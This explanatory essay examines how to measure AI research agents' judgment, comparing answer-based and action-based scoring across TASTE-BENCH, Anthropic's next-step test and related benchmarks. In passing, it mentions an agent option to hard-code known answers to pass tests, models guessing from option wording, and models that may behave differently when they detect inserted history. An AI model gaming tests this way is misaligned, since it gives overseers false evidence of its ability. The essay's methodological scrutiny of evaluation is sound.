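# Whether an AI research agent's judgment should be scored by its answers or its actions

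## What it means to score a research agent by its answers or by its actions

A research agent is a language model that works on a research task over many steps, using tools such as code, search and experiments. It has to choose which hypothesis to test, which result to trust, and when to give up on an approach. Research judgment, which several papers call research taste, is the ability to make good choices of this kind before anyone knows the outcome. Agents now do much of the coding and experimenting in machine-learning research, but according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends.

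An evaluator can measure a research agent's judgment by stopping the agent when several directions are open and asking which is best. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the agent continue and score the direction it takes or the result. The two methods can score the same agent differently, and researchers disagree about which of them measures judgment.

The papers also differ in how broadly they define taste. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) uses the word for the judgment of which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also includes choosing problems and interpreting results, but tests only the judgment about experiments. A good score for choosing experiments is therefore weak evidence that an agent chooses problems well.

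### One decision, scored both ways

*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a decision from a real machine-learning run. The agent has to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding, the table of numbers that represents each word or piece of a word. The corruption has raised the model's loss (its prediction error) from about 2.55 to 10.5. The agent has tried filling the table with random numbers, which made the loss worse. It has also compared the table with that of a smaller, healthy model, found the entries too small by a fairly steady ratio, and begun to suspect that somebody scaled the table down. It could now retrain the damaged table on text while leaving the rest of the model alone, or try a finer range of scaling factors and keep the best one. Earlier attempts ran out of time, which counts against retraining.

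This moment is a decision point because more than one direction is open and the choice affects the result. The history is everything the agent has seen and done up to then, including its commands, their output and its own notes. The option set is the list of directions the agent has to choose from, which here are retraining and rescaling.

To score answers, the evaluator copies the agent's history into a separate conversation, asks the question there and records the reply. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this on what they call a scratch copy, which the agent never sees again. They ask the agent what it makes of its latest evidence and how likely it thinks success is if it continues or stops, then compare both replies with what it does at the same step of the real run. The question can offer written options or ask for a ranking, a forecast or a proposal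 in the agent's own words.

To score an agent by its actions, an evaluator lets it keep working from the decision point. This further work is called a continuation. Language models choose their words partly at random, so continuations from the same history can differ, and the evaluator can run many of them. The evaluator can then count how many turn to retraining or measure the loss each one reaches. These two measurements can disagree, because an agent may choose the better direction and then write a faulty training script.

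How much the script matters depends on the executor, which carries out the chosen direction. In an ordinary run, the agent is the executor. Jaffe and Sherburn have the model under test design the experiments and a second model, the same one in every run, write the code. Kanke also gives the proposed experiments to a separate executor.

Measuring an agent's judgment can change its choice or later conduct, an effect psychologists call reactivity. For example, a question that mentions retraining during the live run might lead the agent to reconsider that option after dropping it. Asking the question on a scratch copy protects the rest of the run, but the question still prompts the copy to think about the matter before it replies.

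### What a score can be evidence for

In testing theory, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The primer in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two ways an interpretation can go wrong, drawn from the psychologist Samuel Messick: the test may leave out part of the attribute it is supposed to measure, or its scores may vary with something else. The main objection to answer scores is that they leave out whether the agent acts on what it says. Action scores tend to vary with things other than judgment, such as coding skill, machine crashes and time limits.

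Much of the disagreement over research agents comes from running together three claims that a score might support:

- The agent can tell which direction is better.
- The agent will take the better direction when it is working.
- The work will turn out better as a result.

Any of these can hold without the next. In the embedding case, an agent could choose retraining on the scratch copy but keep adjusting the scale in the live run because it was already doing that. Another agent could start the retraining and lose the result to a bug. An agent could also do well with no judgment at all if it retrained every damaged model and happened to get one where retraining worked.

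The same primer describes the measurement theorist Michael Kane's method of laying out evidence as a chain of inferences from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real domain, and from there to a decision. If a laboratory wants to let an agent direct its own experiments because the agent answers well at decision points, the laboratory is assuming that the agent acts on its answers, that the executor is competent, and that the choices in the test resemble the ones that decide real projects. A high answer score is not evidence for any of these assumptions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, recommends that authors state how they intend a score to be interpreted and used before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

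### The case for answers

The argument for scoring an agent by its answers starts from the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does. A native speaker who says "I swimmed" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to machines and illustrates it with infants. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but when they watch a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support because they expected it to fall. Their poor motor control had hidden this knowledge, and psychologists discovered it by choosing a measure that did not depend on motor control.

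On this view, poor execution can hide a research agent's good judgment, just as poor motor control can hide what an infant knows. Pan and colleagues point out that the outcome of a run depends on execution and the environment as well as judgment, so a bad outcome does not show that the agent chose badly. To test whether an agent can tell which research direction is better, the evaluator should ask it directly and hold execution and the environment constant. If the agent still prefers the worse direction when it has nothing to build or debug, the evaluator has better grounds for saying that it lacks judgment than a failed run would provide.

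Scoring answers also has practical advantages. A reply takes a tiny fraction of the computing time of a research run, for which Jaffe and Sherburn allow up to 40 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor. Every model can also answer from the same history, whereas agents that work freely soon reach different situations, some with harder choices than others, which makes their choices difficult to compare.

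Asking an agent for an answer removes the noise of execution, but it does not give direct access to what the agent knows. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot reply in the format a test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities they assign to possible completions. A correct answer can also come without competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who does well by cheating, and a model that guesses the right direction from the wording of the options is in much the same position.

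### The case for actions

Economists have long distrusted what people say they want. Paul Samuelson's 1938 theory of revealed preference infers preferences from people's real choices. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. They object that in most earlier work, models state preferences "without facing the consequences". In their experiments, a model names the task it prefers and then has to do it.

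In that design, the model still states its choice in words, but the choice counts as an action because it determines what the model does next. By the same test, some choices called "revealed" are answers. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) counts a model's choice in a described moral dilemma as a revealed preference, although the choice has no consequences for the model or anyone else. Wang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study, which told models that they controlled a runaway trolley.

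Applied to research, the argument is that judgment matters only through the actions it leads to, and that an agent can give an answer without having to carry it out. On the scratch copy, an agent can recommend retraining without waiting for it to finish or dealing with the timeouts. In the live run, it has to start the job and spend the budget, and handling those pressures is part of being a good researcher.

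Actions are an imperfect record of judgment too. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain a person's actions from the person's real interests, and list reasons the two can differ, including complexity and passive acceptance of defaults. They also give an example in which a person's plans and actions conflict. An investment costs 4 units of satisfaction and returns 6 one period later, and the person gives anything in the future half weight. Well in advance, the cost counts as 2 and the return as 3, so the person plans to invest. When the day comes, the cost counts as 4 and the return still counts as 3, so the person doesn't invest. The person hasn't lied or misjudged the size of the cost or the return. Language models may or may not weigh costs this way, but the example shows that the same agent can give a sincere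 answer and then act against it.

Defaults are probably the more important worry for research agents. An agent that has spent several steps on the scale of the embedding may continue with it without ever considering an alternative. Someone who favours scoring answers will say that the agent's judgment was never engaged, while someone who favours scoring actions can reply that noticing a decision is part of judgment, and that asking the question on the scratch copy alerts the agent to the decision, especially if the options are written out. This is hard to settle by experiment because the disagreement is about what "judgment" should include. The broader meaning seems right for an agent that works alone, since nobody will be there to point out decisions. An agent that advises a person who already sees the choice doesn't need to notice it independently.

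### Who decides which choice was right

Both kinds of score need a standard of correctness, and researchers have used three.

One way to score a research agent's judgment is against the recorded outcome. In the embedding case, Pan and colleagues had two attempts by the same model that reached comparable points and then diverged. The attempt that retrained the table reduced the loss to 7.38, while the best rescaled version reached 10.15. Retraining therefore gets the hindsight label, which marks the direction that turned out better in the recorded runs. Graders can then use the label to score any model's answer at the point where the attempts diverged, or the direction a new continuation takes from there.

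A label of this kind is an estimate, because it comes from one result for each direction. An agent with good judgment picks the direction $c$ with the higher $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, c]$, where $h$ is the history and $U$ is the measure of success. This is the average result over all the ways the work might go from there. If retraining would win seven times out of ten, a label from a single pair of runs would be wrong three times in ten, and an agent with perfect judgment would score only 70% over many such decisions.

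Scoring with hindsight can also reward a choice that was unreasonable when the agent made it. Pan and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to fool an image classifier by changing as few pixels as possible. Before the decision, a combination of several attacks had succeeded on 80% of the sample images and a one-pixel attack on 43%. The label still marked the one-pixel attack as the better choice, because the combination later exceeded an unstated time limit on the full set. Pan and colleagues removed the question from their test.

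When no outcome is available, evaluators usually rely on expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers, who scored them. It uses expert judgment because much safety research concerns the risks of future systems or the hidden intentions of models, which nobody can yet check. But the experts often disagreed, sometimes about whether a technique would work and sometimes because one of them had misread the proposal. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their differences in pairs, and kept only the comparisons with a clear, high-confidence gap in score. This makes the standard more dependable but leaves out the questions on which the field is divided. A model that agrees with the experts can also still be wrong, since experts can share a mistake.

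The remaining standard is what human researchers did next. Anthropic took real sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate model that could see how the session ended then judged whether the researcher's step or the tested model's was better. The researcher's step is a baseline rather than a correct answer, and how hard it is to beat depends on which moments the evaluator selects. Anthropic chose moments where the researcher's step left room for improvement, so the comparison is better suited to tracking progress from one model to the next than to ranking models against researchers.

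## TASTE-BENCH: choosing between two written directions

The embedding decision is one of 502 questions in TASTE-BENCH, a benchmark Pan and colleagues built to measure taste. Each question contains a task, the history of a real run up to a decision point (a "fork"), and two short descriptions of what to do next. The tested model picks one, and its answer score depends only on whether that choice matches the hindsight label.

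Most of the questions (390) come from 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agents at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in real code repositories. The other 112 come from 1,132 runs on machine-learning research tasks, published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### How a recorded run becomes a question

For 172 of the questions, Pan and colleagues paired two attempts at the same task, one that passed and one that failed, nearly always by the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the questions. It read both attempts in full, looked for the point where they diverged, and described each direction as a neutral next step in one to three sentences. The tested model receives the history of the successful attempt up to just before the choice.

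The attempts ran separately from the start, so their histories are comparable but not identical. This weakens the argument that only chance decided which attempt took which direction, because an earlier finding in the successful attempt may have made its choice work. Pan and colleagues told the question writer to reject a fork if earlier differences revealed the better option, but this safeguard depends on the question writer noticing those differences.

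The remaining 330 questions come from detours, in which an agent commits to one direction, fails, and recovers by taking another in the same run. The question writer has to quote the commitment, the failure, the change of direction and the success. A program checks that the quotes are genuine and in order, and that the quoted failure contains an error signal. The question then presents the tested model with the situation just before the mistake.

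In one of these runs, an agent had to find the formula that produced a column of numbers from five inputs. It had worked out that the answer was close to 1/X4 and that the remainder fell as X3 rose. One option was to build the remainder from X3 by simple addition and subtraction, with a linear fit as a guide. The other was to try every permitted function of X3. The agent tried the first option, and its formula was still off by as much as 0.54. It then tried the second option and found that the remainder was the cosine of X3, which fitted all 1,000 rows. The label marks the second option as better.

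In a detour, however, the agent took the better direction only after a failure. The label assumes that this direction would have worked just as well from the fork. That assumption is safe for the formula, but less safe when the failure revealed something about the environment that the agent needed to know.

The question writer considered 4,657 candidate forks and kept 1,809. Its instructions excluded forks decided by a crash, a typo or luck, and options no competent engineer would consider. Four other models then tried to answer each question from the two options alone, without the task or the history. If all four answered correctly, Pan and colleagues removed the question as trivial. In one such question, the options were to hard-code three known answers and leave every other problem blank, or to use a general method for all of them. This filter left 729 questions. The same four models then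 read the full record, and a question stayed only if all four agreed with its label. That left 502 questions, or 10.8% of the candidates.

### The label and the score

If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the evidence from the two directions, such as test results or losses, and $U$ is again the measure of success, the hindsight label is

$$y = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,2\}} U(E_i)$$

The tested model $\pi$ receives the question $x$, which consists of the task, the history and the two options, and returns a choice $\pi(x)$. Many models change their answer when the options swap places, so Pan and colleagues ask every question in both orders and give credit only if both answers are right. If $x'_n$ is question $x_n$ with the options reversed, the score over $N$ questions is

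$$\widehat{T}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\pi(x_n)=y_n]\;\mathbf{1}[\pi(x'_n)=y_n]$$

A model that always picks the first option scores zero. One that guesses at random each time has a ½ × ½ = 25% chance of being right twice in a row, so 25% is the chance score. The headline score is the equally weighted average of the software and research scores.

But 25% is too low a baseline for a model that answers consistently. Suppose a model can't tell which direction is better and changes its answer with the order on a fraction $f$ of the questions. It will be right in both orders on half of the rest, so it scores $(1-f)/2$. Coin tossing gives $f = 0.5$ and a score of 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its answer on 54 of the 502 questions, so $f$ is about 0.11, and an equally consistent model with no judgment would score about 45%. The scores below look less impressive against that baseline.

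### What the models scored

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the 14 models, with 59.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 59.5% and Claude Opus 5 with 55.5%. Claude Opus 5 led on the research questions alone, with 64.3%. There are only 112 of those questions, so the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points and the order of the top models on them is unreliable.

Pan and colleagues also wanted to know whether questions get harder when the deciding evidence comes later. They gave GPT-5.5 each question with its label and asked how far ahead someone making the choice would need to see before the labelled option was clearly justified.

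| What justifies the labelled option | Questions | Mean of 14 models | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the history | 158 | 62.3% | 79.7% |
| Several hints in the history, taken together | 219 | 42.9% | 57.5% |
| The next observation | 56 | 31.5% | 44.6% |
| A completed check or more substantial work | 69 | 21.0% | 21.7% |

They conclude that the models' errors concentrate where a correct answer requires predicting later work. The pattern is real, but the method partly produces it. GPT-5.5 puts a question in the last group when it finds too little in the history to support the label, and other models that also find little support will tend to get the question wrong.

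In the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than guessing would explain, answering 15 of those 69 questions correctly when an equally consistent guesser would get about 31. Unless most of its order-dependent answers fall in this group, it usually preferred the losing direction in both option orders. The way the questions were selected probably contributes to this. Every detour begins with a direction that appealed to an agent and then failed, and the trivial filter removes many questions in which the winning direction sounds better. The remaining questions therefore include many where the worse direction looked better at the time, so a wrong answer to one of them may reflect either bad judgment or a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

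The second row of the table is probably its best measure of research judgment. No single fact decides those questions, but a careful reader could work out the answer from the information the agent already has. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 57.5% of them correctly.

More reasoning did not help much. Pan and colleagues ran two models at three levels of reasoning effort. Between the lowest and highest levels, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol changed by −0.2 points and that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by +2.2, both within the margin of error. Both models reasoned longest on the questions in the last row, where they did worst. The exception was Luna's score on the research questions, which rose from 43.8% to 54.5%. That is a gain of about 12 questions, too few to support a firm conclusion, but it is a reason not to assume that the software result also holds for research.

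To check whether TASTE-BENCH measures more than general ability as an agent, Pan and colleagues compared the scores of 11 of the models with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix real software bugs and pass the tests. The correlation was 0.63 overall and only 0.37 for the software questions, which should match more closely. They take this as a sign that the two benchmarks measure partly different things. With 11 models, though, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.04 to 0.89 overall and from −0.30 to 0.79 for the software questions. The data are compatible with a strong correlation or almost none, so they do not establish that taste is a separate ability.

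### What the human reviewers confirmed

Pan and colleagues asked two people to review 100 questions, including 30 that the filters had removed. For each question, each reviewer chose a direction, then read summaries of what had happened and judged which direction was better. Of the 200 final judgments, 172 named one of the two directions, and 170 of those (98.8%) agreed with the label.

The reviewers' initial choices would have been more informative, because they would have given a human score on the same test. Pan and colleagues collected those choices but do not report how often they were right, so we can't tell whether 59.7% is poor or about what a good engineer would score from the same material. Baig and colleagues provide a human comparison for their separate, similarly named test of research proposals. They estimate human agreement at 77% on its 92 pairs, while the model Claude Fable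 5 reached 60%.

It is much easier to agree after seeing the outcome. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six models rate actions in a text-based household game, where an agent might have to heat a mug before putting it on a table. They took actions from successful runs and asked whether each had helped achieve the goal. All six models gave higher ratings when they could see the rest of the run, even if they weren't told the outcome. The average rating from one model, JEV, rose from 0.41 to 0.59. If people react similarly, the 98.8% shows that the labels match the records, but is little evidence of whether anyone could have identified the better direction at the fork.

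The same applies to the filter for undecidable questions. The four models that checked the labels saw whether each direction had passed and what it had scored, and had to say which produced the better outcome. Their agreement helps catch mistakes in the record, but it is weak evidence that the choice at the fork caused the difference in outcomes.

### Recognising a good direction and thinking of it

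The tested model is told that there is a decision to make, shown both candidates, and told that exactly one is better. In the formula task, the better option is to try every permitted function of X3, which is most of the solution. A model can recognize this as a good idea without being able to come up with it.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured a similar gap on exam questions. They removed the options from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and had models answer in their own words. Accuracy fell by more than 20% across models, and the ranking of the models changed. These questions have one right answer, but a research decision can have several good ones, so the size of the gap may not carry over. The change in ranking is more worrying for anyone who wants to use multiple choice to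 compare agents' judgment.

Chandak and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, it got 41% right, compared with 23% without the training. The trivial filter in TASTE-BENCH guards against such shortcuts and seems to have removed the obvious ones. On the software questions from parallel attempts, the four judges guessed the label correctly from the options alone 76% to 86% of the time before filtering and 35% to 64% afterwards. But those judges had no training on the task, and a trained model might still find patterns in how GPT-5.6 Sol words the better option.

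This matters for Pan and colleagues' claim that taste can be trained. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on half of the software questions, and its score on the other half rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Its advice also helped another agent complete more tasks, but good advice would help whether the model based it on the history or on the wording of the options. Running the trained model on the options alone would show how much of the gain comes from wording.

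The question writer was told to reject a detour if a competent engineer at the fork could not have proposed the better direction. This partly addresses the objection about recognition, because the tested model is unlikely to get credit for recognising a direction that only hindsight could suggest. It is still unknown whether the model would have proposed the better direction itself.

A fixed pair of options can also hide good judgment. A model that would rescale the damaged embedding and then retrain it cannot give that answer. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives a constructed example of how misleading a test can be when it accepts only the recorded action. One agent takes the recorded action 20% of the time and an equally valid alternative 70% of the time, so it succeeds in 90% of cases. Another takes the recorded action 40% of the time and the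 alternative 10% of the time, so it succeeds in only half. The test gives the second agent twice the score of the first. TASTE-BENCH doesn't mark unlisted directions wrong, but it gives models no way to propose them.

The most important option missing from the benchmark is to check before deciding. According to GPT-5.5's annotations, one further observation would settle 56 of the questions, and a quick test would settle another 56. A sensible agent with tools would often open the file or run the test first. The tested model has no tools and must choose immediately, so a low answer score on these questions is a poor guide to what the same model would do in real work.

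### A history that another agent made

An agent's earlier choices determine which decisions it has to make later. In TASTE-BENCH, another agent has made those choices, and the tested model might never have reached the same position. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) points out this problem in tests of phone-operating agents. It also describes a related problem, which is that a reconstructed history may leave out the reasoning the tested model would have produced on the way. Its partial remedy is to put the model's own reasoning into the history wherever its action matches the recorded one.

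The tested model in TASTE-BENCH also gets less information than the original agent had. Pan and colleagues cut the middle out of command outputs longer than 700 characters and reduce each file edit to the file's name. The model may therefore have to choose how to continue a piece of code without being shown what the last edit changed.

Inheriting another model's history can greatly affect a model's performance. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had one model start a software task and another finish it. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7% of the tasks alone, but only 67.5% when it took over from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna and inherited Luna's full history. When the researchers deleted the history but kept Luna's code changes, Sol solved 79.7%. Most of the damage therefore came from reading what Luna had thought and tried. When Luna took over from Sol, the stronger model's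 history helped. Luna solved 63.6% of a slightly different selection of tasks alone, 75.4% when it inherited Sol's code changes, and 81.0% when it also inherited Sol's history.

These are action scores, and a history might affect a single answer less than it affects hours of work. Still, they suggest that a TASTE-BENCH score depends partly on whose history the model reads. Questions from parallel attempts use the history of the attempt that succeeded, which may contain useful groundwork. The models averaged 58.1% on the parallel software questions and 35.9% on the software detours. Pan and colleagues attribute this gap to the clearer difference in outcomes between parallel attempts and to the difficulty of spotting a mistake before the original agent did. Better histories could also explain part of the gap.

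A model's familiarity with the text could also affect its score. GPT agents produced all the software histories, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked first, wrote the options. Claude Opus 5 trails GPT-5.5 by nine points on the software questions but matches it on the research questions, whose histories come from four Claude models and DeepSeek V3. Differences in ability could also explain this pattern, and nobody has tested the models on the same forks with histories from different authors.

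On the other hand, GPT-5.5's similarity to the original agent didn't help it avoid the original mistakes. In the software detours, agents running on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 had taken the losing direction every time. GPT-5.5 picked the winning direction in 47.4% of them, about what a consistent guesser would score.

Presenting the history as the model's own puts the model closer to the position of a working agent. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish inserted or edited text from their own earlier output at rates better than chance, and a model that notices may behave differently. Pan and colleagues avoid this by telling the tested model that it is evaluating another agent. But the model then answers as a reviewer, with no stake in the work so far.

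An agent's own past can affect it quite differently from a history it is given. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents faced a task for which their earlier experience was out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time after doing the earlier task themselves. When a hand-written history replaced that experience, they succeeded 88% of the time if the history included a step that checked the stored result, and 58% if it didn't. The agents largely copied the checking habit from the text. The histories in TASTE-BENCH are less artificial because they come from real runs, but a model could still pick up a habit from them that it would not have shown in its own run.

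These objections matter less when the score is used to choose an adviser, since an adviser reads other people's work and comments on it. They are serious if the score is meant to predict how the model would direct its own research.

### Clear outcomes, or rules instead of outcomes

TASTE-BENCH keeps only decisions with a clear winner. Pan and colleagues have good reason to do this, because if two directions end up about equal, or a bug decides between them, the label doesn't measure judgment. The filter makes the test cleaner but narrows the skill it measures. Much of research consists of choices between directions of similar promise, or choices whose value becomes clear only in a later project, while the tasks here all have an automatic score at the end of a single run. The research questions from parallel attempts also come from just eight tasks. A score of 60% on TASTE-BENCH therefore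 doesn't mean that a model would make good decisions 60% of the time in ordinary research.

Writing rules for what counts as right avoids noisy outcomes altogether. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this in RD-Bench, a set of 2,000 artificial cases. For each case, a program generates a description of a research project, including its hypotheses, experiments and evidence, so the tested agent doesn't inherit another agent's run. A rule then supplies the correct answer. The questions cover ten types of decision, such as whether the evidence is sufficient, when to stop, and whether to continue, modify, branch or abandon a direction.

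Zeng and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on such cases and tested it on a research field that was not in its training data. It scored 89.4%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model without that training, scored 36.4%. The small model got every question about sufficient evidence and stopping right. The more likely explanation for the gap is that the small model learned the rules from its training examples, while DeepSeek had to guess them. Better research judgment than DeepSeek's would be surprising in a model of that size.

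The value of the score then depends on whether the rules describe good decisions, and the only check so far is discouraging. On 60 cases from an earlier version with three types of decision, Zeng and colleagues compared the rules' answers with those of an independent model that had not seen the rules. The two agreed 25% of the time, against 23% for random answers. The independent model may have been wrong, but until experienced researchers agree with the rules, RD-Bench measures only how well a model has learned them. The labels in TASTE-BENCH are noisier, since one pair of runs can favour the wrong direction, but they at least depend on what happened when an agent tried the work.

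## Anthropic's next-step test: proposals in the model's own words

In Anthropic's next-step test, a model proposes its own next step rather than choosing between two given directions as it does in TASTE-BENCH. A separate Claude model that has seen how the session ended then decides whether the proposal is better than the researcher's step.

The test uses 129 moments from sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between January and March 2026. Anthropic's researchers were working with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why training kept crashing or why a benchmark score was low. At each moment, the researcher took a detour that led the work astray before it got back on track. The tested model sees only what came before the detour.

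Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, or about 66 of the 129 moments. Claude Mythos Preview won 64%, or about 83, in April 2026. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The rise would be only just larger than chance could explain if the two models had faced separate sets of moments, but they faced the same ones, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

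Anthropic's chart of the results also includes a line called the practical ceiling. To produce it, a model read the whole session and wrote an "ideal" next step. The line shows how often a proposal can win when its author already knows what went wrong. Even a model with perfect judgment would probably fall short of it, because some detours look sensible until they fail.

### What an open question repairs

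Anthropic describes an incident that shows why it matters whether a test gives the model options to choose from. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time and traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. If an evaluator had turned this into a choice between two directions, one option would have been to test the environment settings, and reading it would have given the model most of the idea. With an open question, the model has to think of the settings itself.

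An open question also lets the model combine two approaches or propose a quick check before it commits to anything. It removes the clues that a question writer can leave in the wording of the better option. It gives less away about the situation too, because a researcher has to decide what to do next at every point in a session, whereas two written options reveal that there is a particular choice to make.

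The model still proposes its next step from an existing history, in which a person has already chosen the problem and usually settled what would count as solving it. These earlier decisions can be harder. When METR (2026) gave the later model Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, it saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR observed this in a single task and didn't score it, so it doesn't contradict the 64%. Such choices are part of research judgment, but the next-step test mostly leaves them to the researcher.

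The history also affects the human side of the comparison. The researchers already had Claude's help, and some of their detours may have started with Claude's suggestions. So the test compares a model with a person working with a model, and can't show how either would do alone.

### A judge that has seen the ending

A program can check whether a model picked option A, but a free-text proposal needs a judge to read it and decide how good it is. Anthropic uses Claude as the judge, so the judge might simply prefer the way Claude models write.

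To check for this, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. A judge that always favoured Claude's proposals would have given them far more wins. But the check doesn't rule out a smaller bias, because nobody knows how often the proposals should have won. If a fair judge would have given them 10%, a 20% win rate would still reflect bias. Experienced researchers could settle this by grading a sample of the same pairs without knowing who wrote which step.

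A separate problem is that the judge is shown where the researcher's step led but has to estimate where the model's proposal would have led. This favours the model at detours, where the researcher's step has known faults and the proposal has only possible ones, and favours the researcher at strong moments, where the researcher's step has visibly worked. In the household-game study by Liu and colleagues, models rated the same actions more highly when they were shown the successful run that followed. A similar effect here would raise the 64% and lower the 20%.

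The judge's scores must depend on more than the ending. If they depended only on the ending, the judge would favor the models in nearly every detour and almost none of the strong moments. Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would also score about the same, since both faced the same 129 endings. The 13-point difference between them must come from the proposals, although it could reflect clearer writing as well as better ideas.

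There is also a good argument for letting the judge see how the session ended. The sessions were investigations, and many investigations have a fact to find. Once the judge has seen that a debugging flag caused the crashes, it can tell fairly reliably, without trying either, that checking the environment settings would have led towards the cause and that replacing the hardware would not. The judge is much less reliable when the proposal is to build something new, such as a different training method, because the end of the session may not show whether that method would have worked.

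### How the mix of moments decides the result

The gap between 64% and 20% means that the overall result depends heavily on which moments go into the test. Suppose that every moment is either a detour or a strong move, that a share $s$ of them are strong, and that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the detours and 20% of the strong moments. Its overall win rate is then

$$W(s) = 0.64(1-s) + 0.20s = 0.64 - 0.44s$$

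With an even mix of detours and strong moments, the model wins 42% of the time. Its win rate falls below half once strong moments exceed about 32% of the total. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the detours. If it also won 20% of the strong moments, its win rate would fall below half once they exceeded about 3% of the total.

This arithmetic is an illustration, not an estimate of how the models compare with researchers. Anthropic gives the 20% for its models in general, not for Mythos Preview. Many real decisions are also neither detours nor strong moves, and the models' win rate on those is unknown. But the arithmetic shows that a model could win on 64% of detours while the researcher still usually makes the better choice overall. A laboratory also couldn't get the benefit of the 64% by handing over only the decisions that researchers get wrong, because Anthropic identified those decisions by looking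 at what happened afterwards.

A second researcher would probably do well on the same 129 moments too. Anthropic selected each moment because one person's choice turned out badly, and a colleague who read the same history would often have chosen something else. If colleagues also beat the recorded step 64% of the time, Mythos Preview would be about as good as a colleague at this task, but if they beat it 80% of the time, the model would be clearly worse. This comparison would be more informative than the practical ceiling, because the colleague and the model would have the same information.

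Anthropic considers the test relevant to whether a model could eventually run an investigation, because day-to-day research is largely a chain of next-step decisions. That is a reasonable argument for measuring single steps. However, the sessions in the detour set all got back on track, so somebody noticed that the work had gone wrong and changed course, and the test does not score that recovery. A model running its own investigation would have to recover from its own mistakes, and a single proposal provides no evidence of whether it can.

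In its risk assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model to be well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers.

### Scoring a proposal by its similarity to the researchers' choice

One can also score free text by comparing it with what the researchers did, without judging which idea is better. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* because they see evaluating an arbitrary research decision as an open problem.

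Gong and colleagues built their dataset, ResearchTrails, from the code histories behind 599 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The histories come from Git, software that records successive changes to code. GPT-5.6 Sol grouped these changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as adding a dataset or replacing part of a method. In the main test, a model is given a project's first one, two or three decisions and predicts the next.

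A judge model gives the prediction up to two points for acting on the same component of the project and up to two for performing the same operation on it. The total therefore runs from 0 to 4. The judge also compares the specific settings, but the score leaves them out. The rubric includes these examples, in which AdamW is a common optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) and batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment:

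| The researchers' decision | The model's proposal | Component | Operation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the optimizer to AdamW | Test AdamW against the current optimizer, then choose | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Switch the optimizer to AdamW | Switch to a different method of splitting text into tokens | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Set the batch size to 32 | Set the batch size to 128 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Raise the batch size to 128 | Lower the batch size to 32 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

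The first row shows how scoring by similarity can penalise a better idea. Testing AdamW before adopting it is usually more careful, but the proposal loses a point because the researchers adopted AdamW directly. The third row is scored too leniently, since the proposal gets full marks even though its batch size is four times the researchers', which could make a real difference to the training.

The score depends on what the researchers chose, regardless of how well it worked. In the embedding case, if the recorded researcher had rescaled the damaged table, a model that proposed retraining would get full marks for the component but lose marks for the operation, even though retraining reduced the loss much further. The researchers in ResearchTrails later abandoned 11.5% of their decisions without a clear replacement. A model that predicts one of these decisions gets full marks, while a model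 that proposes something more promising may get none. On Anthropic's 129 detours, this method would give the highest score to a model that repeated every mistake.

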